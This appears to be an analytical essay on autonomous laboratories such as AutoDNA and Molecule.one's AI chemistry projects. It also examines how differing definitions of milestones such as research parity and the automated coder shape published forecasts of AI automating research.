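Coley (2026), in *AI & the Discovery of Molecules through Autonomous Laboratories*, describes an "execution gap" between today's autonomous laboratories and ones as reliable as the best human scientists. Part of the gap is in the instructions. A biologist knows what "mix gently" means, but a pipetting robot needs a volume, a speed and a number of strokes. Jiang et al. (2026), who built a system that turns biological protocols into robot code, argue that the aim, the quantities and the limits of the equipment must stay consistent from the plan to the bench, so a plausible written protocol is not enough. *Towards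 Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists contamination, sample mix-ups, slow drift and unnoticed failures as difficulties that biology adds.

### AutoDNA

On 4 November 2026, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University published a paper in *Nature* about AutoDNA, a laboratory in which LLM agents plan and run experiments on DNA. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering*, had described an earlier version. A user types a request in ordinary language, and the following happens:

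1. A planning agent drafts one or more procedures, with help from an agent that searches the scientific literature.
2. Another agent checks which chemicals are in stock, and the planner drops any procedure that needs something else.
3. A programming agent turns the procedure into code for the instruments.
4. An execution agent runs the code as instruments become free, checks the results and reports them to the planner.
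5. If the results aren't good enough, another agent suggests why, and the planner changes the procedure and tries again.

In the AutoDNA laboratory, robotic arms and pipettes move samples between more than twenty instruments, including heaters, a centrifuge and a machine that reads DNA sequences. The programming agent uses the instruments' documentation to reduce each one to a few simple commands. For a thermal cycler, which heats and cools samples, the commands set the temperature and start the machine. When the researchers removed these descriptions, the agent wrote only an outline that no instrument could run. IT之家's *上海交大构建 AI 原生科学实验室 AutoDNA 装置* ("Shanghai Jiao Tong University builds the AI-native laboratory AutoDNA") contrasts this design with "add-on" laboratories, where experts set up the instruments and procedures in advance and AI helps with only some of the steps.

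According to a news report on the website Freedom Bunker, in one of the four applications in the *Nature* paper, AutoDNA had to improve a method that uses an enzyme to build DNA one letter at a time. Wu and colleagues describe how the agents did this in the earlier version. The agents compared two washing liquids and kept the better one, then added a detergent and increased the amounts of cobalt chloride, enzyme and building blocks. The success rate for each added letter rose from 93% to 98%. The agents then tried a shorter reaction, which lowered the rate slightly, so they stopped.

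Those few percentage points matter because a strand is complete only if every step succeeds. If each step succeeded 93% of the time, about 56% of eight-letter strands would be complete. The researchers measured 97.7% for the improved method, which gives about 83%. That matched the best results people had reported, but a strand of a hundred letters would still be complete about one time in ten.

Another application was to store text in DNA and read it back. In the 2025 version, a user asked the system to store "Intelligence is the ability to adapt to change". The agents devised a code, and the robots made 78 short strands, stored them and sequenced them. The system recovered the sentence exactly after 9,365 steps on 25 instruments, which took almost seven days. The run in the *Nature* paper also recovered the data without error. It took 11,382 operations, according to Nakamura (2026) in *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか*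 ("How far can AI work in the laboratory?").

AutoDNA's other two applications were identifying a cancer mutation that clinical tests had already detected and running several experiments at once, which it did 3.2 times faster because of how it scheduled them. In one of the 2025 tests, three users submitted jobs together and two needed the same heater. The agents rewrote one procedure to use a thermal cycler, and all three jobs took 304 minutes instead of 473.

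People had built the laboratory and chosen the goals, and they still restocked the chemicals and maintained the machines. None of the four applications was an attempt to discover something new about living things. By the task definition, AutoDNA automated a large part of a molecular biologist's work, both at the desk and at the bench. It also ran a real cycle when it improved the DNA synthesis, because it guessed why the yield was low, tested the guess, and kept or dropped the change. But the user had set the goal of increasing the yield, so the agents never had to decide what was worth investigating.

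### The Chalmers yeast system

Ross King's group at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden gave its drug-finding robot, Eve, more freedom to choose a question than its predecessor Adam, which had worked on a single type of question. The group updated Eve with LLMs and automated reasoning, and supplied it with data on yeast's genome and metabolism and the results of earlier studies. Wik (2026) reports in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* that the system picked out promising questions about yeast, recommended experiments to answer them, evaluated the results and refined its account of how yeast works.

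Wik's article, which the university published, announces new discoveries without describing any of them, so it is better evidence that the system can complete the cycle than that the cycle produced much of value. King says that scientists remain essential for setting research priorities, interpreting the broader meaning of results and overseeing the ethics. He and his co-author Ievgeniia Tiukova expect such systems, for now, to take over the routine cycles of hypothesis and experiment without replacing scientists.

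### A month of chemistry

The company Molecule.one built its laboratory with AI as the intended main user. In October 2026 it and Google combined Google's Gemini 4 Argon model with Maria, Molecule.one's chemistry AI, to see whether AI could come up with a research idea worth pursuing. IT之家 gives the dates:

1. On 2 October, people gave the AI a broad assignment. They wanted valuable new reagents that would make new kinds of reaction possible, and they wanted each reaction to take place in one container, to keep costs down.
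2. Within three days, the AI chose a reaction and wrote a detailed plan. It proposed to remove a single nitrogen atom from a molecule and so join two common building blocks by a bond between carbon atoms. Many drugs contain structures of this kind.
3. On 12 October, Maria took half an hour to plan 384 experiments, each on two starting compounds. Human chemists then adjusted the plan.
4. Two days later, robots began the experiments. After another six days, Maria had analysed the data. Some intermediate products looked promising, but the nitrogen had not come out as planned.
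5. Chemists tested the products and found the reason. Nearly all the experiments used the same two starting materials, which reacted badly with each other.
6. One of the AI's experiments had left out that pair, and it worked. Chemists did some checks of their own, then asked the AI to plan a second round that replaced the troublesome material and changed other conditions. The robots ran 96 experiments, and 37 succeeded.
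7. In the final round, the robots ran seven complete one-container reactions, and six gave the intended result. By 1 November, the team had concluded that the reaction worked with a wide range of starting compounds, and it published a preprint.

People chose the kind of result they wanted, and the AI chose the reaction. Robots did most of the handling, although the chemists ran some of the tests themselves. Maria analysed the data from the first round, but people worked out why that round had failed. King would weigh that intervention heavily, so the project does not meet the cycle definition, even though the AI had the original idea.

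The chemists had adjusted the plan without noticing the problem, and the team wrote that the AI had not noticed it in advance either. The large number of experiments gave little protection because nearly all shared the same flaw. Mixing only the two materials beforehand would probably have revealed it. The AI might also have found the flaw afterwards by comparing the one success with the failures, but the chemists intervened first. UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction* adds that the AI misinterpreted some of the papers it cited.

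Molecule.one had done a similar project with OpenAI, and the two companies announced it in June. OpenAI says it gave GPT-5.4 and Maria the open-ended goal of improving one of several important types of reaction. Molecule.one's chief executive, Piotr Byrski, describes the division of work in R&D World's *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist*. People wrote the prompts. GPT-5.4 chose a reaction that drug chemists often use and suggested that a mild oxidant would improve it. People approved the experiments with minor corrections, Maria ran and analysed them, and GPT-5.4 proposed a second round. People then checked the results by hand and wrote the paper.

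Over 10,080 reactions, the average yield rose from 16.6% to 25.2%. The chemists repeated 14 combinations by hand on a larger scale, and 11 gave higher yields than before. This is reassuring because a fault in the robots or in Maria's analysis was unlikely to affect reactions that people ran with different equipment.

### Credit for a discovery

The idea of removing a nitrogen atom predates October 2026. UChicago News' *Building molecules like Tinkertoys?* describes a method that a University of Chicago group published in *Nature* in 2021. The AI's contribution is at most a particular way of doing it, with particular starting materials and in one container. That may still be very useful, since chemists often make progress by making a difficult reaction easy. But someone who heard only that "AI found a way to delete a nitrogen atom" would also credit the AI with the Chicago chemists' idea.

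In the June project, Molecule.one searched a standard chemistry database for earlier published work and asked four outside chemists whether the result was new enough to publish. They said it was. Byrski's claim was more modest. He called the use of the oxidant in this reaction "underexplored" and said that the project was the first to test it broadly.

A database search can't find another laboratory's unpublished findings. On 23 September, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*). A later New York Times article, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, reported that a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

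Both statements could be true, because "helped to discover" could mean a lot of help or a little. If a group has measurements it can't explain and a model suggests what the enzymes do, the group deserves credit for the evidence and the model for the explanation. The model would deserve much less credit if the group had already suspected the explanation and typed it into the conversation. In either case, the enzyme system would look equally new to anyone who knew only the published literature.

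The earlier evidence missing from Adam's database had at least been published, so anyone could check it. To divide the credit for the enzymes, an outsider would need a dated record of what the Copenhagen group knew, what it told Claude and what Claude then suggested. Another laboratory could also give a model the published literature without the group's findings and see whether it reached the same conclusion. Success would show that the findings weren't necessary, while failure would suggest that the group had supplied something important, though it could also be due to chance.

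The answer affects forecasts as well as reputations. If Claude needed four years of other researchers' measurements, running more copies of Claude would not produce more such discoveries unless laboratories also made more measurements.

### Whether physical work counts

One view is that people can do the physical work while an AI does the thinking. An LLM can already write instructions for a technician, who can work in any ordinary laboratory and doesn't need special code for each instrument. Supporters of this view would say that an AI that has the ideas and interprets the results is doing the science, just as a professor who no longer works at the bench is still a scientist.

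Even a very large automated experiment may be one that people could have done by hand. Che, Thavarajah and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo Bioworks' robotic laboratory and had it look for cheaper ways to make a protein without living cells. Their best mixture cost 40% less per gram of protein than the previous best. The system tested over 36,000 mixtures in two months, according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. A technician who prepared fifty a day would have taken 720 days, so a dozen technicians could have kept up with the robots, though they would have cost more and probably made more mistakes.

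The Ginkgo project also needed people for more than manual work. Yellowstone Public Radio's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (2026) reports that two of the company's founders, Jason Kelly and Reshma Shetty, still think people have to supply the right questions and constraints. When GPT-5 got access to new chemicals, it put as many as it could into the mixtures, and technicians had to work around the resulting faulty design, which meant correcting the AI's reasoning as well as carrying out its instructions.

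The opposing view is that laboratory work has to be automated too, because it often relies on tacit skill, which people have but can't fully write down. In one of AutoDNA's early tests, the programming agent worked out that the tubes needed lids while they were warm, although the plan didn't mention lids. It also found that it had left a liquid transfer out of its code, so the instruments would have heated and measured empty wells. A good technician would have closed the lids without being told and would probably have noticed the empty wells.

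This is a reason to use people, but it also means that part of the procedure may exist only in the technician's habits. If the technician closes the lids and doesn't mention it, the AI's record of the experiment is incomplete, and another laboratory that follows the record may fail. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes between the conditions a system specifies, the conditions that actually occur and the conditions the instruments measure. It assesses the whole system, including what people decide and do, so that the label "autonomous" doesn't hide who dealt with the difficulties.

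Robots need explicit instructions, which make it easier to record what was done but take a lot of preparation. According to Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (2026), setting up an experiment on an autonomous laboratory robot is "surprisingly slow", and the laboratory built an AI system to help. Byrski says that existing laboratories are designed around people, so automating one part exposes many small, unforeseen problems and creates bottlenecks in the parts around it. This is why Molecule.one developed its equipment and its AI together. A research institute already equipped with ordinary instruments can't easily do the same.

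When lab robots work, they can also help scientists design better experiments. In *Researchers are building AI-powered robot labs. What does this mean for science?* (Riddle, 2026), Shetty says that she used to rush the design of her experiments so that she could finish the pipetting before going home. Now she spends longer on the design and the robots work overnight. Her account suggests that the physical work was limiting the quality of her experiments as well as their number. Technicians could also have freed up her time, if she could have afforded to hire them.

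Researchers could test the two views by having technicians follow an AI's instructions to the letter and report everything they see, without correcting mistakes or adding missing steps. If the research succeeded about as often as it does with ordinary technicians, the AI would have needed only their manual work. If it failed much more often, ordinary technicians had been supplying some of the science.

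## How the definition changes the forecast

Published forecasts of when AI will automate research range from 2027 to the next century. Forecasters disagree about how fast AI will improve, but they are also forecasting different events, so two people with the same view of AI can publish dates decades apart. Most forecasters give a median, the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened.

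Karnofsky's 2021 odds are for PASTA. In 2023 AI Impacts asked AI researchers about two broader milestones, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports their answers. "High-level machine intelligence" arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" arrives when machines could do the same for every occupation. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AGI. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

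The earlier dates mostly concern AI research alone. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published Thomas Kwa's note *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, which describes a model with eight adjustable numbers. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, dated the first of the group's milestones, the automated coder, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) dated a later milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Ryan Greenblatt gave his own dates, and Cotra's for comparison, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), an essay about software engineering.

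| Forecaster | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated coder: an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work | Median mid-2028 |
| Lifland, AI Futures Project, April 2026 | The same | Median mid-2030 |
| Halstead, AI Futures Project, August 2026 | The same | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
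| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely during 2027 |
| OpenAI, 2026 | An automated AI researcher | Target of March 2028 |
| Cotra, early 2026 | AI research parity: losing the AI would slow AI research more than losing the people | Median early 2030 |
| Greenblatt, Redwood Research, March 2026 | Nearly the same | Median early 2031 |
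| Kwa, METR, February 2026 | Machines can do more than 99% of AI research and development | Median 2032 |
| Cotra, early 2026 | AI production parity: the same test for making chips, power stations and everything else AI needs | Median mid-2032 |
| Greenblatt, Redwood Research, March 2026 | The same test for AI production and for winning wars | Median late 2034 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, 2026 | AGI, as defined above | Median 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, if it arrives before 2100 |
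| AI researchers, AI Impacts survey, 2023 | High-level machine intelligence | Median 2047 |
| AI researchers, AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Full automation of labor | Median 2116 |
| Karnofsky, 2021 | PASTA: AI automates all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology | Over 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060, about two-thirds by 2100 |

Several of these forecasts are conditional. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100, and their median of 2050 applies only if it does. This implies roughly a 40% chance by 2050, so their unconditional median would be later. Since August, the AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if companies moved as fast as technically feasible, and its November date assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. That date also supersedes the earlier ones for the automated coder, because AI that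 can replace researchers can presumably replace their programmers. OpenAI's date is a target, and companies can set targets they have a good chance of missing.

The AI Impacts survey shows how much wording alone can affect forecasts. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every occupation too. Yet the median forecasts for the two milestones are 69 years apart. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) points to another large effect in the same survey. Researchers answered differently depending on whether the question named a year and asked for a probability, or named a probability and asked for a year. The 69-year gap is therefore a poor estimate of how long machines will take to get from one milestone to the other.

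Even a single forecaster's most likely year and median are easy to confuse. In early 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario built around the year it then considered most likely. When the group later published medians for its new model, several newspapers compared them with that year, as its members complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since*. Suppose someone gives 2027 a 25% chance, 2028 a 15% chance and 2029 a 10% chance, and spreads the rest thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is the end of 2029. A newspaper that compared the two would report a delay of nearly three years, although the forecast had not changed.

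### Cotra's milestones

Cotra, who now works at METR, thinks definitions matter more as the expected arrival of powerful AI gets closer. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she writes that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, a different definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. Her 2026 proposals replace words such as "intelligence" with a thought experiment in which all the people leave a sector of the economy and machines have to keep it running without them.

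In farming, output would fall by 100%. Tractors and combine harvesters have made farmers far more productive, and yields would probably drop by well over 90% without them, but no tractor plants a field by itself. Cotra distinguishes three points that a sector might pass as its machines improve:

- Adequacy: without people, output is more than zero for the first time, though it may be very slow and wasteful.
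- Parity: removing the AI would slow the sector more than removing the people.
- Supremacy: output would go up if the people left. Chess has reached this point, since a human partner adds nothing to a modern chess program.

She applies all three to both AI research and AI production, which covers everything from chip factories to power plants, and so gets six milestones. She thought AI research was very close to adequacy, and would not have been shocked to learn it had already got there. She expected parity perhaps a couple of years after adequacy, and supremacy within another year.

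Parity means that AI alone would outpace people alone, but AI alone could still be much slower than the two together. For example, a sector has passed parity if its research would fall to 3% of its current pace without AI and to 4% without people. Still, parity is about what Karnofsky's feedback loop requires.

The automated coder is the parity test applied to programmers. The superhuman AI researcher, as the AI Futures Project described it in November, is a slightly harder version for researchers, because it uses the best researchers in the world. But in the project's 2025 model, the term meant an AI that makes all human researchers obsolete, which sounds more like supremacy. Cotra expects parity and supremacy to be perhaps a year apart, so a forecaster who read only one of the descriptions could be off by a year even with an accurate view of AI progress.

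No company is likely to dismiss its researchers to find out whether its AI can barely manage without them, so Cotra expects adequacy to pass unnoticed. A reader of the AI Futures Project's April update raised a similar objection to the definition of the automated coder. No company has to choose between its programmers and its AI, the reader argued, and for a long time losing either might ruin it. The reader said the effect of losing the programmers could range from "catastrophically harmful" to a big but manageable setback to no loss at all, because the company had already dismissed them as not worth their pay. The AI Futures Project acknowledged these weaknesses and asked for a better idea. Another reader suggested watching for when spending on AI reaches a certain fraction of the payroll. That would be easier to observe, but it measures what a company pays for AI instead of what the AI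 could do without people.

In January, Cotra had proposed a more demanding milestone, the self-sufficient AI population, as a replacement for "AGI". This is a set of AI systems, together with their chips, power supplies, factories and robots, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human died. It would have to repair its own power stations, mine quartz for new chips and invent substitutes when materials ran short. In Planned Obsolescence, she wrote that such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten. She chose this milestone partly because AI systems that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would also destroy themselves.

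Whether AI meets this definition depends on what people have built as well as on how capable the AI is. If AI could run a power plant but people still ran all of them, the AI population would not be self-sufficient. Cotra regards this as an advantage because she expects the companies involved to automate as soon as they can, and anyone who doubts that has a real disagreement with her about the future. The journalist Timothy B. Lee does disagree. In their debate, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, she thought the milestone was nearly imminent and he thought it might never happen. They spent much of it discussing robots, profit incentives and skills that nobody has written down, and evidence could change someone's mind about these. An argument about whether current AI "is AGI" can continue even after everyone agrees on what it can do.

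### One forecaster, several milestones

Comparing one person's dates for different milestones helps isolate the effect of the definition, because it removes most of the disagreement about AI. Greenblatt's medians for AI research parity and for parity in AI production and war are more than three and a half years apart. Cotra's are about two and a half years apart. The two forecasters define the easier milestone in nearly the same way, and their medians for it differ by only one year. So for these two, changing the milestone moves the date more than changing the forecaster does.

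A small change to a milestone's definition can affect a forecast less than new evidence does. Greenblatt gave AI research parity a 30% chance by the end of 2028. He gave perhaps a 26% chance to full automation, meaning that research would slow by only about 5% if the humans left. A few months earlier, he had put full automation at around 15%, and he raised it after seeing AI complete software projects that would have taken people months or years. That increase of about eleven percentage points is larger than the gap of about four points between the two milestones.

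The gap between two medians is also a poor estimate of the wait between two events. Greenblatt's median for AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive work is about 3.5 years after his median for AI research parity, but he expects the wait to be about 1.75 years. Suppose a first step has a 60% chance of taking two years and otherwise takes ten. A second step has a 60% chance of taking one year and otherwise takes nine, regardless of how long the first took. The median for finishing the first step is two years. Both steps go quickly in only 36% of cases, and the next shortest total is eleven years, so the median for finishing both is eleven years. The medians are nine years apart, even though the second step has a 60% chance of taking only one year.

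In January 2026, again in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra gave the odds of reaching three milestones by the end of the year: 10% for near-full automation of AI research, 5% for AI that outperforms the world's leading expert in any domain, and 2.5% for self-sufficient AI. By near-full automation, she meant that the leading company's technical progress would slow by less than 25% if it fired all its technical staff, a threshold she called pretty arbitrary. If each milestone has to come before the next, her odds give each later one an even chance of following its predecessor before the year ended. By March she had written *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) because her forecasts for software engineering already seemed much too conservative.

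Lifland has separated definition from disagreement more precisely, by explaining why he expected the automated coder later than Kokotajlo did. Their model relied on METR's time horizon, which measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. An AI with a one-hour horizon at 80% succeeds on four out of five tasks that take a person an hour. In a comment under the April update, Lifland changed Kokotajlo's settings to his own, one at a time:

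1. Kokotajlo's settings gave June 2028.
2. Kokotajlo thought the horizon was doubling every four months, and Lifland thought every four and a half. This change gave October 2028.
3. Kokotajlo thought an automated coder needed an 80% horizon of one year, and Lifland thought it needed 125 years. This change gave December 2029, almost exactly the date from Lifland's own settings.

Four of the eighteen months came from differences over the trend, and fourteen from differences over what an automated coder must be able to do. Lifland attributed the fourteen months mostly to Kokotajlo accepting a lower success rate and counting the tasks as shorter, partly because the two men measure teamwork differently. If a hundred programmers spend fifteen months on a program, the work can be counted as a fifteen-month task or a 125-year task. The fourteen months are therefore partly a matter of definition,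 even though both men defined the milestone with the same sentence.

A 125-fold difference in the requirement is almost seven doublings, which would take 31 months at four and a half months each. In the model, later doublings come faster, so the higher requirement adds less time than that.

The AI Futures Project's simplest model from August has the same property. It is based on "uplift", which is how many times faster programmers work because of AI. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the amount above 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The amount above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 21 months and gives May 2028. Because the trend is so fast, raising the requirement from 20 to 32, the median figure in the group's full model, adds only three and a half months. An error in the estimate of current uplift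 can matter more. If uplift in August was really 1.2, the top of the range in a METR study that METR itself thinks came out too low, the date is nearly a year later.

### The arithmetic of partial automation

Suppose machines do a share *s* of research instantly and people do the rest at their old speed. Work that used to take 100 days now takes 100 × (1 − *s*) days, so research runs 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast:

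| Share done by machines | Days left out of 100 | Speed of research |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 | 10 times |
| 99% | 1 | 100 times |

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. It assumes that *s* is a share of the time, not of the number of tasks, that people can move to the remaining work without loss, and that they spend no extra time instructing the machines or checking their output. It also assumes that doing more of an automated task can't make up for doing less of another.

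The forecast depends on whether the automated share is measured in working hours or in elapsed time. If a project spends 40 of its 100 days waiting for experiments, a machine that does all the thinking instantly cuts the project to 40 days, making it only 2.5 times as fast. The machine has automated 100% of the working hours but only 60% of the elapsed time. If it also chose experiments well enough to halve the rounds of waiting, the project would take 20 days and run five times as fast.

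How long the gain takes to arrive matters as much as its size. Going from 90% to 99% automation raises the speed of research tenfold, but spread over twenty years that is a gain of about 12% a year. Machines could achieve it by taking over 11% of people's remaining work each year, which would leave people with about a tenth of the work they did at the start. A research director in the middle of this change might notice nothing more dramatic than a series of good years, which bears on Vinding's doubt about the same step.

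The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones analysed this kind of process in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). In their model, the economy needs many tasks that substitute poorly for one another. When machines take over a task, its product becomes cheap and abundant, and people spend a shrinking share of their money on it, as they have with food since farms mechanised. Growth then depends on whatever is still essential and hard to improve. If machines take over a steady fraction of the remaining tasks, automation can continue forever without growth accelerating. They also apply the model to research itself and find that if machines could do every task, growth could explode under some conditions.

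Amdahl's law is the extreme case in which tasks can't substitute for one another at all. Kwa adopts it in METR's note as a deliberately cautious assumption. The AI Futures Project allows a little substitution in coding, since a team with almost unlimited programming might build twenty crude versions of a tool instead of working out in advance which would be best. With its median setting and unlimited machine labour, the standard formula raises the speedup from Amdahl's law to the power of 1.5, so the gains at 50%, 90% and 99% automation become about 3, 32 and 1,000 times.

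AI research also needs computing power to run its experiments, and this pulls the other way. Kwa's formula for research output multiplies two terms:

research output = (*L*/(1 − *f*))^α × *C*^ζ

Here *L* is the number of human researchers, *f* is the automated fraction of tasks and *C* is computing power. The exponents α and ζ determine how much extra labour and extra computing help. In the middle of Kwa's ranges, α is about 0.21. At 99% automation, each remaining task gets 100 times as much human labour, but with the same computers and staff, research output would be only about 2.6 times as high as before (100 to the power of 0.21). Kwa still expects research output to rise between 300 and 3,000 times by 2035, because he also assumes rapid growth in computing power, which has more effect than the growth in labour.

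The choice of 99% affects Kwa's date more than the choice between 20 and 32 affected Kokotajlo's. He assumes that *f* follows an S-shaped curve, so machines approach 100% but never reach it. The curve rises with effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. In the middle of his range, going from 90% to 99% takes about 900 times as much effective compute, and going from 99% to 99.9% takes a further increase of about 700 times. At the rate he assumes for early 2026, effective compute grows thirteenfold a year, so each step would take a little over two and a half years. If Kwa had used 90% for his headline forecast, the same model could have given a date around 2030. He puts little weight on his exact date, which came from about fifteen hours of work.

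Speed is also a poor measure of independence. By Amdahl's law, an uplift of 20 means that people still do 5% of the original work. A reader of the August update objected that any uplift multiplied by zero programmers is zero. Cotra's tractor example illustrates the same point. The AI Futures Project replied that AI is gradually taking over more of the coding and will eventually do all of it, so uplift is a fair measure of how close that point is. This is plausible if the last 5% resembles the rest, but much less plausible if it consists of deciding what to build. If the trend line that Epoch AI hopes for tracked uplift as well as the fraction of tasks automated, it would show whether the two keep rising together.

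### Progress at Anthropic

METR recently estimated that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration is due to AI. Lifland and colleagues infer from this that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which is compatible with Anthropic's report that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI.

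A speed-up of 1.7 could mean that Anthropic has automated less than half of its research or nearly all of it. If labour were the only input, machines would have done about 41% of the work. With the middle exponent in Kwa's formula, they would have had to do about 92% of it to produce the same speed-up, because most of the benefit of extra labour is lost when computing power stays the same.

Lifland and his co-authors didn't need to settle this, because they compared the speed-up directly with the one in *AI 2027* and found reality five months ahead of the scenario. In August they had judged that progress was at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace on a range of measures, and Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher arriving before 2029 at 50%. By November they all thought it would probably arrive in 2027. The milestone had kept its name, so this time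 the shift of a year or more came from a new estimate rather than a new definition.

That is a large change to base on an uncertain number. If the true acceleration were 1.3 and AI caused 80% of it, AI's contribution would be a speed-up of only about 1.2. If the acceleration were 3, AI's contribution would be a speed-up of about 2.4. The authors published quickly because they thought the subject urgent. They admitted that the modelling might contain errors, but thought these very unlikely to undermine the main conclusion. The superhuman AI researcher also needs research taste, the ability to choose directions and experiments well, and the evidence on that is mixed. Greenblatt wrote in March that taste and judgement were improving substantially more slowly than AI's general ability to do tasks. In August Brendan Halstead cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5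 matched "expert humans", but only on tasks whose answers are easy to verify.

### From AI research to the other sciences

Most of the early dates in the table are about AI research, whereas Karnofsky's 50% by 2060 is about all of science and technology. A forecaster who uses the first to predict the second needs an argument that one leads to the other. Cotra sets out such an argument in Planned Obsolescence:

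1. At AI research parity, millions of artificial researchers work on AI instead of thousands of human ones.
2. AI improves much faster, and within about a year people no longer contribute anything to AI research.
3. The resulting systems can learn a new skill from far less data than today's need. They learn to operate robots, to mine, and to make semiconductors.
4. Companies install these systems throughout the production of AI and build enough robots for them to operate.
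5. Producing AI without people takes such a wide range of physical and scientific skills that the systems can then outdo people at practically any physical goal whose success an outsider could judge.

If this is right, someone who wants to know when machines will do biology should watch AI research rather than biology. The AI Futures Project similarly forecasts that the superhuman AI researcher will be followed by an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and then by artificial superintelligence. It defines superintelligence as an AI whose lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional. In December 2025 Lifland gave a 60% chance that superintelligence would follow the automated coder within three years.

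These later dates are less certain than the earlier ones. The model calculates progress in AI research and then converts it into general ability, and the AI Futures Project describes the conversion as very rough. The forecasts can't be used as evidence that success at AI research carries over to chemistry, because the model's builders assumed how far it does. The model also leaves out the automation of chip-making and of the wider economy, so Lifland and Halstead shorten their forecasts by hand to allow for it. Halstead also adjusts in the other direction by setting a six-month minimum on the time from automated coder to expert-level AI in a quarter of his simulations, in case the model has missed research steps that can't overlap.

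In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that science will speed up as part of a broad automation of the economy, along with construction, manufacturing and office work, rather than being automated first. In their view, research takes much more than abstract reasoning. A medical scientist also handles samples, runs equipment, manages people and works with hospitals, and an AI that could do all of that could do most other jobs too. Because research is a small part of the economy, companies would gain much from using such an AI elsewhere, and would probably do so before it had taken over all of research.

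Their argument is convincing for medicine, but it fits AI research least well of any field, because most AI experiments run on computers. Cotra could accept everything they say about medical scientists and still expect AI research to be automated first. She would then disagree with them about her third step, whether much better AI could learn the remaining skills quickly or would need years of experience in factories and hospitals.

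The laboratory projects of 2026 offer evidence for both sides. A better AI might have foreseen the incompatible materials that spoiled the first round of Molecule.one's project with Google. But it couldn't make yeast grow in an hour, so fields with slow experiments would speed up much less than AI research until somebody found faster experiments.

The two views also predict different orders of events. If Cotra is right, an AI company should reach research parity while most other occupations still look much as they do now, and the physical sciences should speed up a few years later. If Erdil and Barnett are right, AI should already be doing a large part of the work in many industries by the time any science can be done without people. A forecaster who finds both plausible should move the date for all science forward by less than the date for AI research.

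### What the methods take for granted

None of the milestones in the table requires a particular kind of AI. A company would have an automated coder whether the program was an LLM or something nobody has thought of yet. But many of the methods for forecasting the milestones' dates assume that today's kind of AI will reach them.

Davidson's compute-centric model is an example. It forecasts AI that can do 100% of cognitive tasks, in four steps:

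1. Estimate how much effective compute it would take to train such an AI, using comparisons with the human brain.
2. Estimate how much less would be enough to automate 20% of the tasks.
3. As effective compute grows from the lower figure to the higher one, let AI take over a growing share of the research into software and chips.
4. Let that research make software and chips better, which increases effective compute further, and repeat until the share reaches 100%.

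The first step assumes that a finite amount of training, with methods like today's, is enough. If research needs an ability that such training never produces, the model will still give a date. Davidson's original settings gave 2040. Computing power and software have since improved faster than he expected, and according to the AI Futures Project, the same model with newer data and an unchanged definition gives dates about ten years earlier, in the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE, a later model from Epoch AI that estimates the training requirement in the same way, gives 2034.

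Extrapolating time horizons involves a similar assumption, because METR has measured them on LLM-based systems doing mostly software tasks. The extrapolation is also sensitive to whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last, which nobody can measure directly. Kwa found that changing this setting in the AI Futures Project's earlier model could move the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049, a wider range than most changes of milestone produce.

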